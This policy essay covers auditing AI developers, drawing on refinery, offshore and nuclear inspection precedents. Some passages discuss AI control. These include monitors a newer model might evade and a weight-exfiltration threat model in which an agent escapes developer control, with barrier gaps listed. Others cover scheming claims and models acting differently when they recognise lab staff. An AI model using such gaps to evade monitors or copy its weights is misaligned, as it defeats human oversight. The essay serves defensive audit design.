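Staffing changes are the easiest to leave out of reviews. According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013), badly managed reorganizations and budget cuts greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe at Texas City. It cites a 2002 survey in which only 44 percent of chemical companies included organizational changes in their reviews. CSB asked OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, to name these changes explicitly in its rule. OSHA replied that the rule already covered them where they affected safety, and promised to send its inspectors a memorandum.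 CSB still considered this inadequate in 2013, partly because a memorandum is easier to withdraw than a rule. In Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a lawyer who advises employers guesses that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel managers have read OSHA's 2009 memorandum on the subject.

### What changes at an AI developer

An AI developer makes changes of at least five kinds that could undermine an audit's conclusions.

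| What changes | Example | What a reviewer should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A more capable model takes over the company's internal agents | Whether it can get around monitors that contained the old one |
| Training | Extra training makes an existing model better at programming | Whether its behavior changed along with its skill |
| Tools and permissions | Agents gain access to the internet or to shared code | What they could damage by combining new access with old |
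| Safeguards | Staff raise the threshold at which a monitor sends an alert | Which past incidents the new setting would have missed |
| Staff | Experienced responders move to another team | Who can now stop a dangerous test at night |

These changes happen at different speeds. A developer may release a major model every few months but adjust permissions and monitors daily. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems while delaying its next model (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, 2026). Those repairs presumably made the company safer, but no committee could have fully reviewed each one. More than 100 employees also moved to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). A reviewer might welcome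 that move and still want to know who had taken over their previous work.

Developers also find it harder than refineries do to decide whether a replacement is like-for-like. An engineer can compare a new valve with its specification, but nobody has a complete specification for how a model should behave. An updated model may keep the old one's name and match its test scores, yet act differently when it meets an obstacle while working as an agent, so a cautious reviewer would treat every new version as a change.

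### How many changes an auditor has to read

Suppose a developer makes one material change a month. If each annual audit report is published three months after the audit, it is already about three changes behind when it comes out, and 15 behind just before the next report appears. Faster reporting would help only a little, because even a report published immediately after the audit would be 12 changes behind a year later.

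An auditor can read the records of all 12 major changes. The company may also make thousands of smaller ones, and for those the auditor can take a random sample. If 10 percent of changes skip the required review, the chance that a sample of 22 contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90, or 90 percent

A sample this small is likely to reveal skipped reviews only if they are common. If the company skips the review for 1 percent of changes, the auditor would need to check about 230 changes to have the same chance of finding an unreviewed one. Even if all 22 changes in the smaller sample were reviewed, the auditor could not rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that the company skips the review for about one in eight changes.

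The auditor must draw the sample from the changes themselves, such as software updates and new permissions that computers logged automatically. A sample from the company's file of completed reviews would miss every change that skipped one. For each change, the auditor can then check:

1. whether a review exists;
2. whether someone approved it before the change took effect;
3. whether the reviewers had the right expertise and considered the main danger;
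4. whether the change that staff made is the one the reviewers approved.

Software could do the first two checks for every change, leaving the auditor more time for the others. After a fatal explosion at a chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, in 2013, CSB similarly told the company to measure both whether it had reviewed every change that needed review and how good the reviews were.

Mundy recommends that managers track how many temporary changes have passed their due date, because reviewers may have judged them safe only for a short time. At an AI developer, temporary changes would include opening internet access for one test or switching off a monitor during repairs. Mundy also describes a faster procedure for emergencies, with a fuller review at the first opportunity. An auditor should count how often staff use this procedure, since people in a hurry may label ordinary changes as emergencies.

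Auditors can therefore test a company's change process without reviewing each change. But a good result doesn't guarantee that the changes are safe. All the reviewers may have missed the same danger, as they might have missed the nitrates at Flixborough, and a random sample could easily omit the change that matters most. Auditors should also review the changes that look most dangerous, and report those results separately from the random sample's.

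### Audit conclusions that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions on which each conclusion depends, such as the model version, its safeguard settings and how people gain access to it. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it. They want deep assessments of slow-moving matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, and a fresh review after events such as a training run or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest.

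The scheme has precedents. Companies with information security certificates have to maintain their controls between audits, and aviation companies must seek an amended approval if changes take them outside the terms of their current one. But AI systems may change far more often than companies in either field do, and there is no agreement on how large a gain in a model's abilities should trigger a new review.

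If every material change canceled the whole audit, a developer that made 12 such changes a year, each taking two weeks to review, would be without a valid audit for 24 weeks, nearly half the year. Giving each conclusion its own expiry conditions would avoid this. For example, a finding that the safety chief can stop a release might remain valid when a new model is introduced, but a finding that the monitors catch the model's misbehavior should expire.

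A new model can also make the auditor's tests unreliable. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Krywko reports an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which models answered the same tasks differently depending on who they believed was asking. They tended to be more cautious with employees of AI labs. The differences were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person. An auditor should therefore recheck the test method as well as the result whenever the model changes.

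Under this scheme, the company would usually be the first to know of a change, and Brundage and colleagues want it to warn the auditor in advance. But the company also has the strongest reason to call a change minor, especially if an expired audit would stop it from using a model. The auditor should therefore write the list of triggers before the changes happen and receive automatic notice of each one. For changes not on the list, the company could give its view, but the auditor should decide.

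### Limits that a regulator approves in advance

The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get approval in advance for some changes. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to do this. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could create. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

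Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as the software still detects 95 percent of strokes in a fixed set of tests. To have the software look for tumors as well, the company would have to apply again.

The FDA decides in advance which changes are acceptable, and the manufacturer then judges whether each change fits the plan. This leaves the company less room for argument than a general duty to report anything "material". A numerical limit would have made it harder for Boeing to overlook the significance of making the 737 MAX's flight-control software more powerful.

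Such limits would suit permissions and safeguards at an AI developer. A regulator could allow the company to give its agents new tools for reading documents, but require a review before the agents gain internet access or the power to alter their own monitors. It could let staff tune a monitor as long as the monitor still caught a fixed share of past incidents. The regulator would also need to limit total permissions, because agents can combine several that each seem harmless.

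The method works much less well for a new frontier model. Stroke-detection software has one purpose and a measurable error rate, while a general-purpose model may gain abilities that nobody listed before it was trained. A developer could promise not to use a model that scored above a set limit on a cybersecurity test, but that limit would cover only the dangers somebody had thought to test for.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

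*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include a "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially, according to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

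Critics have focused on how little such a wait would delay AI progress. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent, and Lifland calls his own highly uncertain.

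The wait is useful to an auditor mainly because it gives time to examine the new model before it starts to change the company's other systems. Fourteen days may be too short, since METR's evaluator spent three weeks on just part of one monitoring system at Anthropic. Sixty days would allow a focused review if evaluators had guaranteed access from the first day. A law would also have to require a review during the wait and let the regulator extend the wait if the reviewers found a serious problem.

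Anthropic's version applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Häggström (2026) quotes this wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. The promise restricts only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. The company therefore has to decide whether a model is advanced enough to trigger the wait and whether a project counts as capabilities research. The second decision may be harder, because if engineers use the new model to speed up the software that runs all of Anthropic's experiments, they could accelerate capabilities research without ever assigning the model to it. An auditor could check computing records for projects that used the model during the wait, and ask staff about the doubtful ones.

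A developer could also avoid the trigger by improving its models in small steps. If each of five models is 4 percent better on some test than the last, the total improvement is about 22 percent, though no single step might seem significant. A regulator should compare each model with the last one that went through a full review, not with its immediate predecessor. It could also make the wait automatic for every new model and let the developer start early only if an independent evaluator agrees that the change is minor.

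## Should an audit cover everything or follow one safeguard in depth?

An auditor with 60 days before a developer deploys a new model could check every safeguard briefly or examine a few thoroughly. Most safety audits take the broad approach. The auditor reviews the company's management system, which includes its policies, training, risk reviews and incident reports, and samples records from each part. A vertical-slice audit instead follows one hazard or safeguard from design through testing to daily operation.

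Deep examinations of nuclear plants and offshore platforms have found dangerous faults that broader checks missed. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the deep examinations had more time and more specialists, or began after someone had warned of a problem. An auditor can also choose the wrong safeguard to examine in depth, and needs a broad view of the company to choose well.

### Barriers and bow-tie diagrams

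A vertical slice usually follows a barrier, a safeguard that prevents a specific accident or limits its harm. Guidance from Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, divides barriers into technical, organizational and operational elements. Suppose a platform must shut off its gas supply after a leak. The technical elements are the gas detector and the valve, the organizational element is a trained operator on duty, and the operational element is what the operator does when the alarm sounds. An auditor who examined only the valve could miss that nobody is on duty at night.

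Each barrier needs a performance standard that states, in testable terms, what the barrier must achieve. For example, an inspector can time whether a valve closes within 30 seconds, but "keep the valve in good condition" is too vague to test. The standard should also cover how reliably the barrier must work and how long it must survive in a fire or explosion.

Engineers often arrange barriers in a bow-tie diagram. One dangerous event goes in the middle, with its causes on the left, its possible consequences on the right and barriers along each path. For an oil well, the event might be oil and gas entering the well unexpectedly. Unusually high underground pressure is one cause, and heavy drilling fluid is a barrier against it. An explosion is one consequence, and a device that seals the well is a barrier against that. An auditor can choose a path through the diagram and ask for evidence that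 each barrier on it works.

British law has required a form of this since the 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Offshore operators must identify their safety-critical equipment, and an independent specialist must verify that it is suitable and in good repair. The operator chooses the specialist, so the law does not remove the conflict of interest that affected auditors in Gujarat.

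### What broad ratings missed at Maine Yankee

The NRC began using vertical slices in the mid-1980s. In a safety system functional inspection, a team chose one system, such as the pumps that cool a reactor in an emergency, and checked whether it would work in an accident. The inspectors reviewed the system's design calculations, modifications, maintenance and tests. They found that, after years of modifications, some plant owners could no longer show that equipment would perform as designed.

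The NRC also gave every plant broad performance ratings based on inspection results and other data, which it used partly to decide where to send its staff. Maine Yankee, a plant near Wiscasset, Maine, received two "superior" ratings and two "good" ones for the period from mid-1992 to early 1994, according to the Portland Press Herald (1994).

In December 1995 someone alleged that the plant's engineering company had knowingly used inadequate analyses to justify an increase in the reactor's power. The NRC's inspector general found problems with the analyses and weaknesses in the agency's review of them. The NRC then limited the plant's power and sent in a special team of 25 people, including three representatives of the state of Maine. It chose only people who had had no significant role in regulating the plant. NRC (2008) estimates that the team spent about 4,000 hours on site over four weeks.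 The team reviewed operations, maintenance and management generally, but examined two safety systems in depth, along with the electrical systems that supported them.

The most alarming discovery was a cut wire that would have kept an emergency cooling pump from starting automatically in an accident. The plant's own tests had missed it. NRC's *EA-96-299* (1998) reports that the wire had apparently been in that condition since 1991, and that the plant found it in 1996 only after prompting by the assessment.

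The assessment and the inspections that followed also found 30 instruments that might have failed if an accident flooded the reactor building. Operators would have relied on some of them to check the water level in the steam generators. The plant had told the NRC in 1980 that seven components were low enough to flood, but 16 years later it had still not corrected several of them.

These faults are good evidence that the broad ratings missed something, because they existed throughout the period when the plant earned those ratings. But the ratings were not wrong about everything, since the special team also considered the plant's operations very good, according to NRC's *Independent Safety Assessment of Maine Yankee Rates Operations Adequate with Significant Weaknesses* (1996).

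Besides depth, the team had the advantages of independent members, many hours and an allegation to investigate. Despite the faults it found, it rated the plant "adequate" and did not call for a shutdown. The company shut the reactor down two months later, and in 1997, after the discovery of further faults, the owners decided that it was not worth repairing. NRC notes that owners of other plants with similar or worse problems chose to pay for repairs, so the closure does not prove that Maine Yankee was unusually dangerous. A reader of the 1996 report would have learned much more from the list of faults than from the overall rating.

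### Testing equipment on British platforms

From 2004 to 2007, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, inspected the condition of nearly 100 offshore installations belonging to 33 companies. Its inspectors concentrated on safety-critical equipment and how companies maintained it. They rated each topic green, amber or red, and used the same ratings for tests of individual items such as emergency shutdown valves, according to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*.

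SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reports that inspectors rated the physical state of the plant "poor" at more than half of the sites and found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance. Meanwhile, the industry's major injuries fell from 75 in 1998–99 to 45 in 2007–08, according to Offshore Technology.

Powell (2008), the head of HSE's offshore division, explains in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* why companies had not noticed the decline. Many performance standards were too general to measure, and some companies used the same standard on installations with different equipment, so managers on shore could not tell whether a barrier met its standard. Companies also did too few full-loop tests, which check a whole chain, for example from the gas detector through the control system to the valve. If a company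 tests each part separately, every part can pass while a broken connection between them stops the valve from closing. The cut wire at Maine Yankee was a fault of this general kind.

Many companies' own audits did not help much, because they were designed to check compliance with procedures rather than to find improvements. Independent verification had also been compulsory for years when HSE found these problems. Powell urged companies to work better with their verifiers, which suggests the companies had not fully used the verifiers' knowledge.

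Results from the ten mobile drilling rigs in the program offer some support for ordinary audits. The rigs generally did better than production platforms, and Powell thought one reason might be that clients audited them extensively before and during each hire. But they did no better than other installations at maintaining safety-critical equipment. Inspectors were particularly worried about the ventilation and doors of the refuges where workers would shelter from smoke, and about the water sprays for fighting fires. All of these had been problems on Piper Alpha.

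HSE had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much the program improved safety. The program's findings are much better evidence that managers can lose track of their safety barriers while injury rates improve.

### The blowout preventer on Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was a mobile drilling rig too. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up from the well it was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 workers. The rig's last defense was its blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the seabed about 5,000 feet below. One ram was supposed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. If the rig lost contact with the preventer, either of two identical control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, should have triggered that ram automatically.

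CSB investigated this explosion too and found wiring faults in both pods. The fault in the blue pod had drained a battery and disabled the pod. In the yellow pod, two coils that should have opened the same valve worked against each other. But another battery had also run down and disabled one of those coils, and CSB concluded that the other coil probably did trigger the ram. By then pressure had buckled the pipe and pushed it off center, so the ram punctured the pipe instead of sealing the well.

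Auditors had warned about maintenance on the Deepwater Horizon rig. In September 2009, BP's auditors counted 390 overdue maintenance jobs, which would have taken 3,545 hours of work. They also noted that parts of the blowout preventer were overdue for the recertification that the manufacturer and industry guidelines recommended every five years. Surveyors hired by Transocean, the rig's owner, raised the recertification problem again in April 2010.

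The CSB's account does not support the conclusion that overdue maintenance caused the disaster. A freshly overhauled ram might also have failed to seal a buckled pipe. A count of overdue jobs also would not have revealed the wiring faults. To find them, an auditor would have had to watch the crew trigger the automatic system with each pod and each coil separately. Federal rules did not then require even a basic test of that system. An audit that examined the blowout preventer in depth would have been more likely to find the faults than one that counted overdue jobs, but it might not have prevented the blowout.

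### How a thief might copy a model's weights

An AI developer can use the same method to examine how it protects model weights from theft. It cannot recall stolen weights, and a thief can remove the model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest extending embedded assessments to the protection of weights, although their recommendations focus on internal use of AI.

In a bow-tie diagram for this hazard, the central event is a person or AI agent starting to copy the weights to a machine outside the developer's control. The left side shows causes, such as a hacker with a stolen password, a dishonest employee, a careless supplier, or an agent with more access than it needs. The right side shows the consequences. Criminals or a hostile government might use the model for cyberattacks, or an agent might keep running where the developer can't stop it.

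The auditor then lists the barriers. The details here are invented, but a real developer should be able to supply them all.

| Barrier | Owner | Required performance | Last test | Open faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval, against stolen passwords and lone insiders | Head of infrastructure | Refuse every request without a second approval | Three weeks ago: refused all 200 trial requests | Nine emergency accounts can skip approval |
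| Encryption, against copied disks | Head of security engineering | Copied files open only on approved machines | Five months ago: passed | Nobody has tested the new backup site |
| Limit on outgoing data, against every cause | Network manager | No more than 1 gigabit per second leaves the systems that hold weights | Two months ago: passed with one account | Nobody has tried splitting a copy among many accounts |
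| Alarm and disconnection, against every cause | Head of security response | Staff cut the connection within 10 minutes | Last month: took 26 minutes at night | Night staff need a manager's permission |

An auditor doing a broad check might be satisfied that each barrier has an owner, a measurable standard and a recent test. One who examined the alarm in depth would ask where the 10-minute standard came from. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The file then contains 8 trillion bits, and a thief copying it at 1 gigabit per second needs about two hours and 13 minutes. If staff take 26 minutes to respond, the thief gets about a fifth of the file. But if the limit on outgoing data fails and the thief gets 10 gigabits per second, copying the whole file takes about 13 minutes. Staff who met the 10-minute standard could still stop the thief before the copy finished,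 but those who took 26 minutes could not.

To test this, the developer could place a dummy file of the same size beside the real weights. The auditor would try to copy it out at night through several accounts, without warning the staff on duty. Afterwards the auditor could read the records of recent real alerts and ask the night staff what they would do if they could not reach a manager.

### When barriers fail together

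Several weak barriers can give strong protection if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a thief has to get past three barriers, each of which fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three at once. The shared cause occurs 1 percent of the time, and each barrier fails separately in another 9 percent of cases. The chance that all three fail becomes:

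0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107, or about 1 in 93

The thief is now almost 11 times as likely to succeed, although no single barrier has become less reliable. The shared cause accounts for about 93 percent of the thief's chance of success. If engineers eliminated every separate failure but not the shared cause, that chance would fall only to 1 in 100. An auditor who examined the three barriers one at a time would miss the effect of the shared cause.

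At an AI developer, the most likely shared cause of failure may be the system that checks who is logging in. A hacker who controls it could approve the transfer, obtain the encryption keys and switch off the alarm. The barriers might also share a supplier, a set of logs, or one overworked engineer who maintains them all. The two pods on the Deepwater Horizon were meant to back each other up, but both had wiring faults and flat batteries.

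An auditor can look for shared causes by listing every account, program, person and supplier that each barrier depends on and noting which ones appear more than once. The auditor should test those first. For example, the developer could give a tester control of an administrator's account and see how many of the barriers still work.

### Testing a developer's claims

Apollo Research proposes a method that starts from what the developer says about its models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. These claims concern scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of unintended goals. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

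- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
- Staff or monitors would detect reasoning about subversion.

Auditing specific claims is useful because evidence can disprove them. A developer that says it "takes scheming seriously" gives an auditor almost nothing to test, but one transcript could disprove the claim that a model never attempted subversion. OpenAI seems to accept part of this idea. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to state which claim each test addresses.

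Proving the third claim is much harder than disproving it, because an auditor would have to check everything the model did. Proving it also depends on the fourth claim, since a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt. An auditor should therefore test the monitors first, perhaps by mixing invented transcripts of subversion with real transcripts and counting how many of the invented ones the monitors catch.

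Checking the first claim requires something close to a vertical slice. Apollo Research proposes in-depth assessments of how a developer trained a model, including the tasks it set, the behavior it rewarded, intermediate versions of the model and the developer's response to warning signs. In November, Apollo announced a four-month pilot at OpenAI that will investigate all four claims.

The barrier method and the claim method work well together. An evaluator could try to disprove the claim that "a thief with one employee's password cannot copy more than a tenth of the weights before staff cut the connection", whereas "Nobody can copy our weights" is too broad to test fully. Developers have a reason to word their claims cautiously, so the auditor should be able to add claims or make existing ones stricter. Apollo's four claims cover only scheming, so all of them could be true at a company that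 loses its weights to an ordinary hacker.

### What a slice can miss

An auditor who follows one safeguard in depth may pick the wrong one, which is a serious weakness of the approach. An auditor who spent a month on the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer would have learned nothing about the cement at the bottom of the well, which failed, or about how the crew would interpret a pressure test, which they misread. A company that knows which safeguard the auditor will choose can also prepare for a deep audit more easily than for a broad one.

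A bow-tie diagram does not solve this, because it shows only hazards that somebody has already imagined, and a neat diagram makes the missing ones easier to overlook. A security team that drew one for model weights a few years ago might have included hackers and spies but not the company's own AI agents. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report similarly omitted the contractor platforms that turned out to lack filters.

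The NRC has made a related argument against relying on occasional deep assessments. In 2008, after part of a cooling tower collapsed at the Vermont Yankee plant, the state's governor and congressional delegation asked for an assessment like Maine Yankee's. The NRC replied that such an assessment was a one-time "snap-shot", while its routine program covered nearly all the same areas every year or two. In one inspection, a team spent about 650 hours on 15 to 20 components from four to six systems, chosen because they mattered most to safety or had the least margin for error. Until 2006, its teams examined two whole systems at a time. The agency was defending its own program, but a one-time assessment does go out of date.

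Brundage and colleagues would let individual audits of AI developers specialize, as long as the audits together cover everything important. That works only if someone tracks what no auditor has examined.

### Combining a broad scan with deep slices

An auditor could begin each year with a scan of every known barrier, checking whether each has an owner, a measurable standard, a recent test of the whole chain and a list of open faults. The auditor would also compare the list of barriers with recent incidents, new uses of AI and employees' worries, to look for hazards the company has left out. Software could gather much of this information, so the scan need not take long.

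The rest of the auditor's time would go into deep slices. Suppose a developer has 24 important barriers, the auditor examines eight each year, chosen at random, and a slice always finds any serious hidden fault in the barrier it covers. If six of the 24 barriers have such faults, the auditor has about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one that year. If only one barrier does, the chance is 33 percent. Random slices are therefore likely to reveal that a company's barriers are generally weak, but in any one year they will probably miss a single dangerous fault.

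For that reason the auditor should choose only some of the slices at random. Four of the eight could go to the barriers whose failure would do most harm, including any system that several others depend on. Two could be random, so that no team can assume it won't be examined. The auditor could base another on a weakness found in the broad scan, and the last on a suggestion from employees or a regulator. For that last slice, the auditor might start from a recent near miss instead of a listed barrier, and trace what happened before looking at the company's bow-tie diagram.

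When a deep audit of one barrier finds a fault, the next broad scan should look for the same fault in the others. For example, if staff tested the limit on outgoing data with only one account, they may have taken the same shortcut when testing other barriers. Checking all 24 barriers for it takes far less time than 24 deep audits.

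## What must happen after an audit finds a fault?

After an audit finds a fault, someone has to repair it and someone else has to check the repair. Auditors had reported overdue work at the Texas City refinery and on the Deepwater Horizon before the explosions there. An auditor usually has no power to order a repair, so whether it happens depends on who receives the finding, what they have to do about it, and who can overrule them if they do nothing.

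The NRC decides in advance most of what must happen after a fault is found at an American nuclear plant, based on how serious the finding is. AI evaluators have no such system. They can report their findings to a developer's managers or board and publish what their agreement allows, but the developer can usually decide whether to act.

### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

The researchers who changed how factories in Gujarat hired their pollution auditors also tested the effect of more frequent visits by the state regulator's own inspectors. They randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants to extra inspections, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials. Each of the 481 plants was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about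 three a year.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that plants complied only slightly more often when the number of inspections more than doubled. According to the notes to the replication data, the regulator followed up inspections in the same way whether or not a plant was in the group given extra ones, which suggests that it did not ignore what the extra inspections found.

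The researchers blame poor targeting instead. Inspectors made the extra visits to randomly chosen plants, where they found fewer extreme violators than at plants they chose themselves. The earlier Gujarat study found that the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant for pollution just above the limit. Many of the extra visits therefore probably uncovered violations for which the plant faced no serious consequences.

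When inspectors could choose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and may have visited those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen this way reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a simulation based on the experiment, not from a direct comparison. The regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, so better information could have improved its choices.

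The experiment shows that a regulator can double its inspections and achieve little if they mostly find faults that nobody will insist on having fixed. It doesn't prove that inspections fail without penalties.

A new AI regulator would know less about where to look than Gujarat's inspectors did, but problems found in one part of a company could help it decide where else to check. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) studies environmental enforcement in Texas, where a violation at one plant can lead to stricter enforcement at the owner's other plants. This helps a regulator find violators without inspecting every plant, provided that plants with the same owner tend to have similar difficulty complying. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a manager at an AI developer marked one fault as closed without repairing it should recheck the other faults that manager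 closed.

### From a colored finding to a shutdown

The NRC grades inspection findings by their importance to safety, from Green (very low) through White and Yellow to Red (high). It uses these grades, along with performance indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, to place each plant in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. The NRC's current manual, issued in May 2026, sets out the response for each column.

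| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the plant identified itself | Baseline inspections |
| 2 | White results | An extra inspection of the plant's analysis of the cause, and a meeting with NRC managers |
| 3 | One Yellow result | A larger inspection, including the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends, and a public meeting |
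| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | A still broader inspection, an outside assessment of safety culture, a meeting with the commissioners and written commitments; the NRC may order a shutdown |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the owner can or will protect the public | A shutdown order |

The grades trigger these responses directly (NRC, 2017). A single White finding normally leads to an extra inspection, even if the plant's managers are persuasive. Officials can depart from the table, but they must document their reasons and report them to the commissioners. The NRC lists 23 departures since 2000, including a 2015 decision to put the Monticello plant in Column 2 instead of Column 4.

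The Action Matrix is compatible with the lesson from Gujarat, where inspectors did better when they could choose where to look. It limits a different freedom, that of officials to ignore what inspectors find.

A serious finding stays open until the plant passes the extra inspection, so a plant can't leave a column simply by waiting. The finding counts even while the owner appeals against its grade. If a poor performance indicator recovers before the inspection, the NRC opens a substitute finding so that the inspection still takes place. A plant in Column 4 must also show that it has carried out its written commitments, and the NRC can keep some extra checks in place for up to two years afterwards.

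The pressure increases when an owner refuses to accept a problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, reports that the owner of Arizona's Palo Verde plant dismissed early findings as isolated events and statistical anomalies. Extra inspections found more problems, and the plant moved through the columns to Column 4. The owner then replaced the plant's senior managers.

That case suggests that escalation can eventually get a company's attention, but nobody has compared plants under the Action Matrix with similar plants outside it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the best category in 2025 and the other five were in the second-best. Those results could reflect safe plants, lenient grading or faults that inspectors missed. The NRC had been using the matrix for two years when workers discovered the cavity in the reactor lid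 at Davis-Besse.

### Inspecting the repair system

American nuclear plants find most of their faults themselves and handle them through corrective action programs. The NRC checks these programs through routine reviews, twice-yearly searches for trends, an annual follow-up of selected problems, and a team inspection that used to take place every two years.

When the agency's staff proposed abolishing the team inspection in 2026, they cited ten years of results. King reports that inspections of how plants find and fix problems had produced 972 findings in that time, more than any other inspection procedure. Only 12 were White, and all 12 came from resident inspectors and regional specialists doing their other work, rather than from the team inspections.

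The commissioners kept the team inspection in a smaller form. Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, give the details:

- The two remaining team members spend 105 to 121 hours at each site every three years.
- It examines only the corrective action program, one of the four areas it used to cover. Inspectors can look at the plant's use of lessons from elsewhere, its own audits and obstacles to raising concerns during the annual follow-ups.
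- The annual follow-ups cover seven to nine problems and take 90 to 110 hours. The two searches for trends take another 20 to 24.

Most of the checking of repairs will therefore continue, but inspectors assigned to the plant, whose objectivity Commissioner Crowell had questioned, will do much of it. The lack of White findings is still only weak evidence that the team added little. The team's job was to judge whether the repair system worked, and a habit of closing repairs too early may not receive a White grade until a particular repair fails.

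An auditor at an AI developer could use the method by picking ten faults that the company has marked as repaired and testing whether they are gone. If 20 percent of the faults marked as repaired remain, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Finding even one would be a reason to examine many more.

### Whom an AI evaluator can tell

Charnock and colleagues describe several places an evaluator could take a serious finding.

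| Recipient | Why it might help | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A senior safety employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | This person can organize a quick repair | The officer may lack authority or want to play down an expensive problem |
| The board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The concern reaches people outside the management team | The body may lack independence or the power to require a repair |
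| The public | Outsiders can judge the evidence and press for action | The developer may be able to redact or block the report |
| A government agency | Officials may have powers to investigate or order changes | Developers may refuse to host evaluators who can report them |

METR's public report on its 2026 pilot at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for escalating a concern. Anthropic still repaired one serious fault, which left some AI agents' activity unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR identified it. That is a good sign, but a quick software repair tests a company's willingness to act less than a finding that meant delaying a model would.

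Charnock and colleagues recommend making a named senior employee accountable for the response and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. If these steps fail, they would allow escalation to government, with the evaluator able to send officials a largely unredacted report. Individual evaluators should also keep their whistleblower rights.

They don't define which findings are serious enough to escalate. The developer and the evaluator should agree on this before the assessment begins, as the NRC does with its color ratings, because a company facing an embarrassing finding has a reason to call it minor.

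### What to publish and what to withhold

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. It would cover the scope of the assessment, the findings and evidence, the main uncertainties and any earlier recommendations still outstanding. The developer would respond publicly, saying which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the others. It would then report on its progress.

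The developer could correct factual errors and redact sensitive information, but not remove a finding because it is unfavorable. The evaluator would control the text and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Existing agreements have given developers more control over what is published. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. Some agreements might also include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings and disclose only that an assessment took place.

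Even narrow redaction rights can lead to disputes. Amodei has proposed letting developers remove commercially sensitive information, and a developer might apply that label to evidence that it overrode a safety objection to meet a launch date. An independent official who can read the full report should settle such disputes.

The strongest argument against publication is that it may make companies less candid. A developer that expects bad publicity may refuse to host an evaluator or may answer questions as narrowly as possible, and its employees may say less. The nuclear industry's own inspectors keep their grades confidential partly for this reason. But if evaluators publish nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has repaired a serious fault or ignored it.

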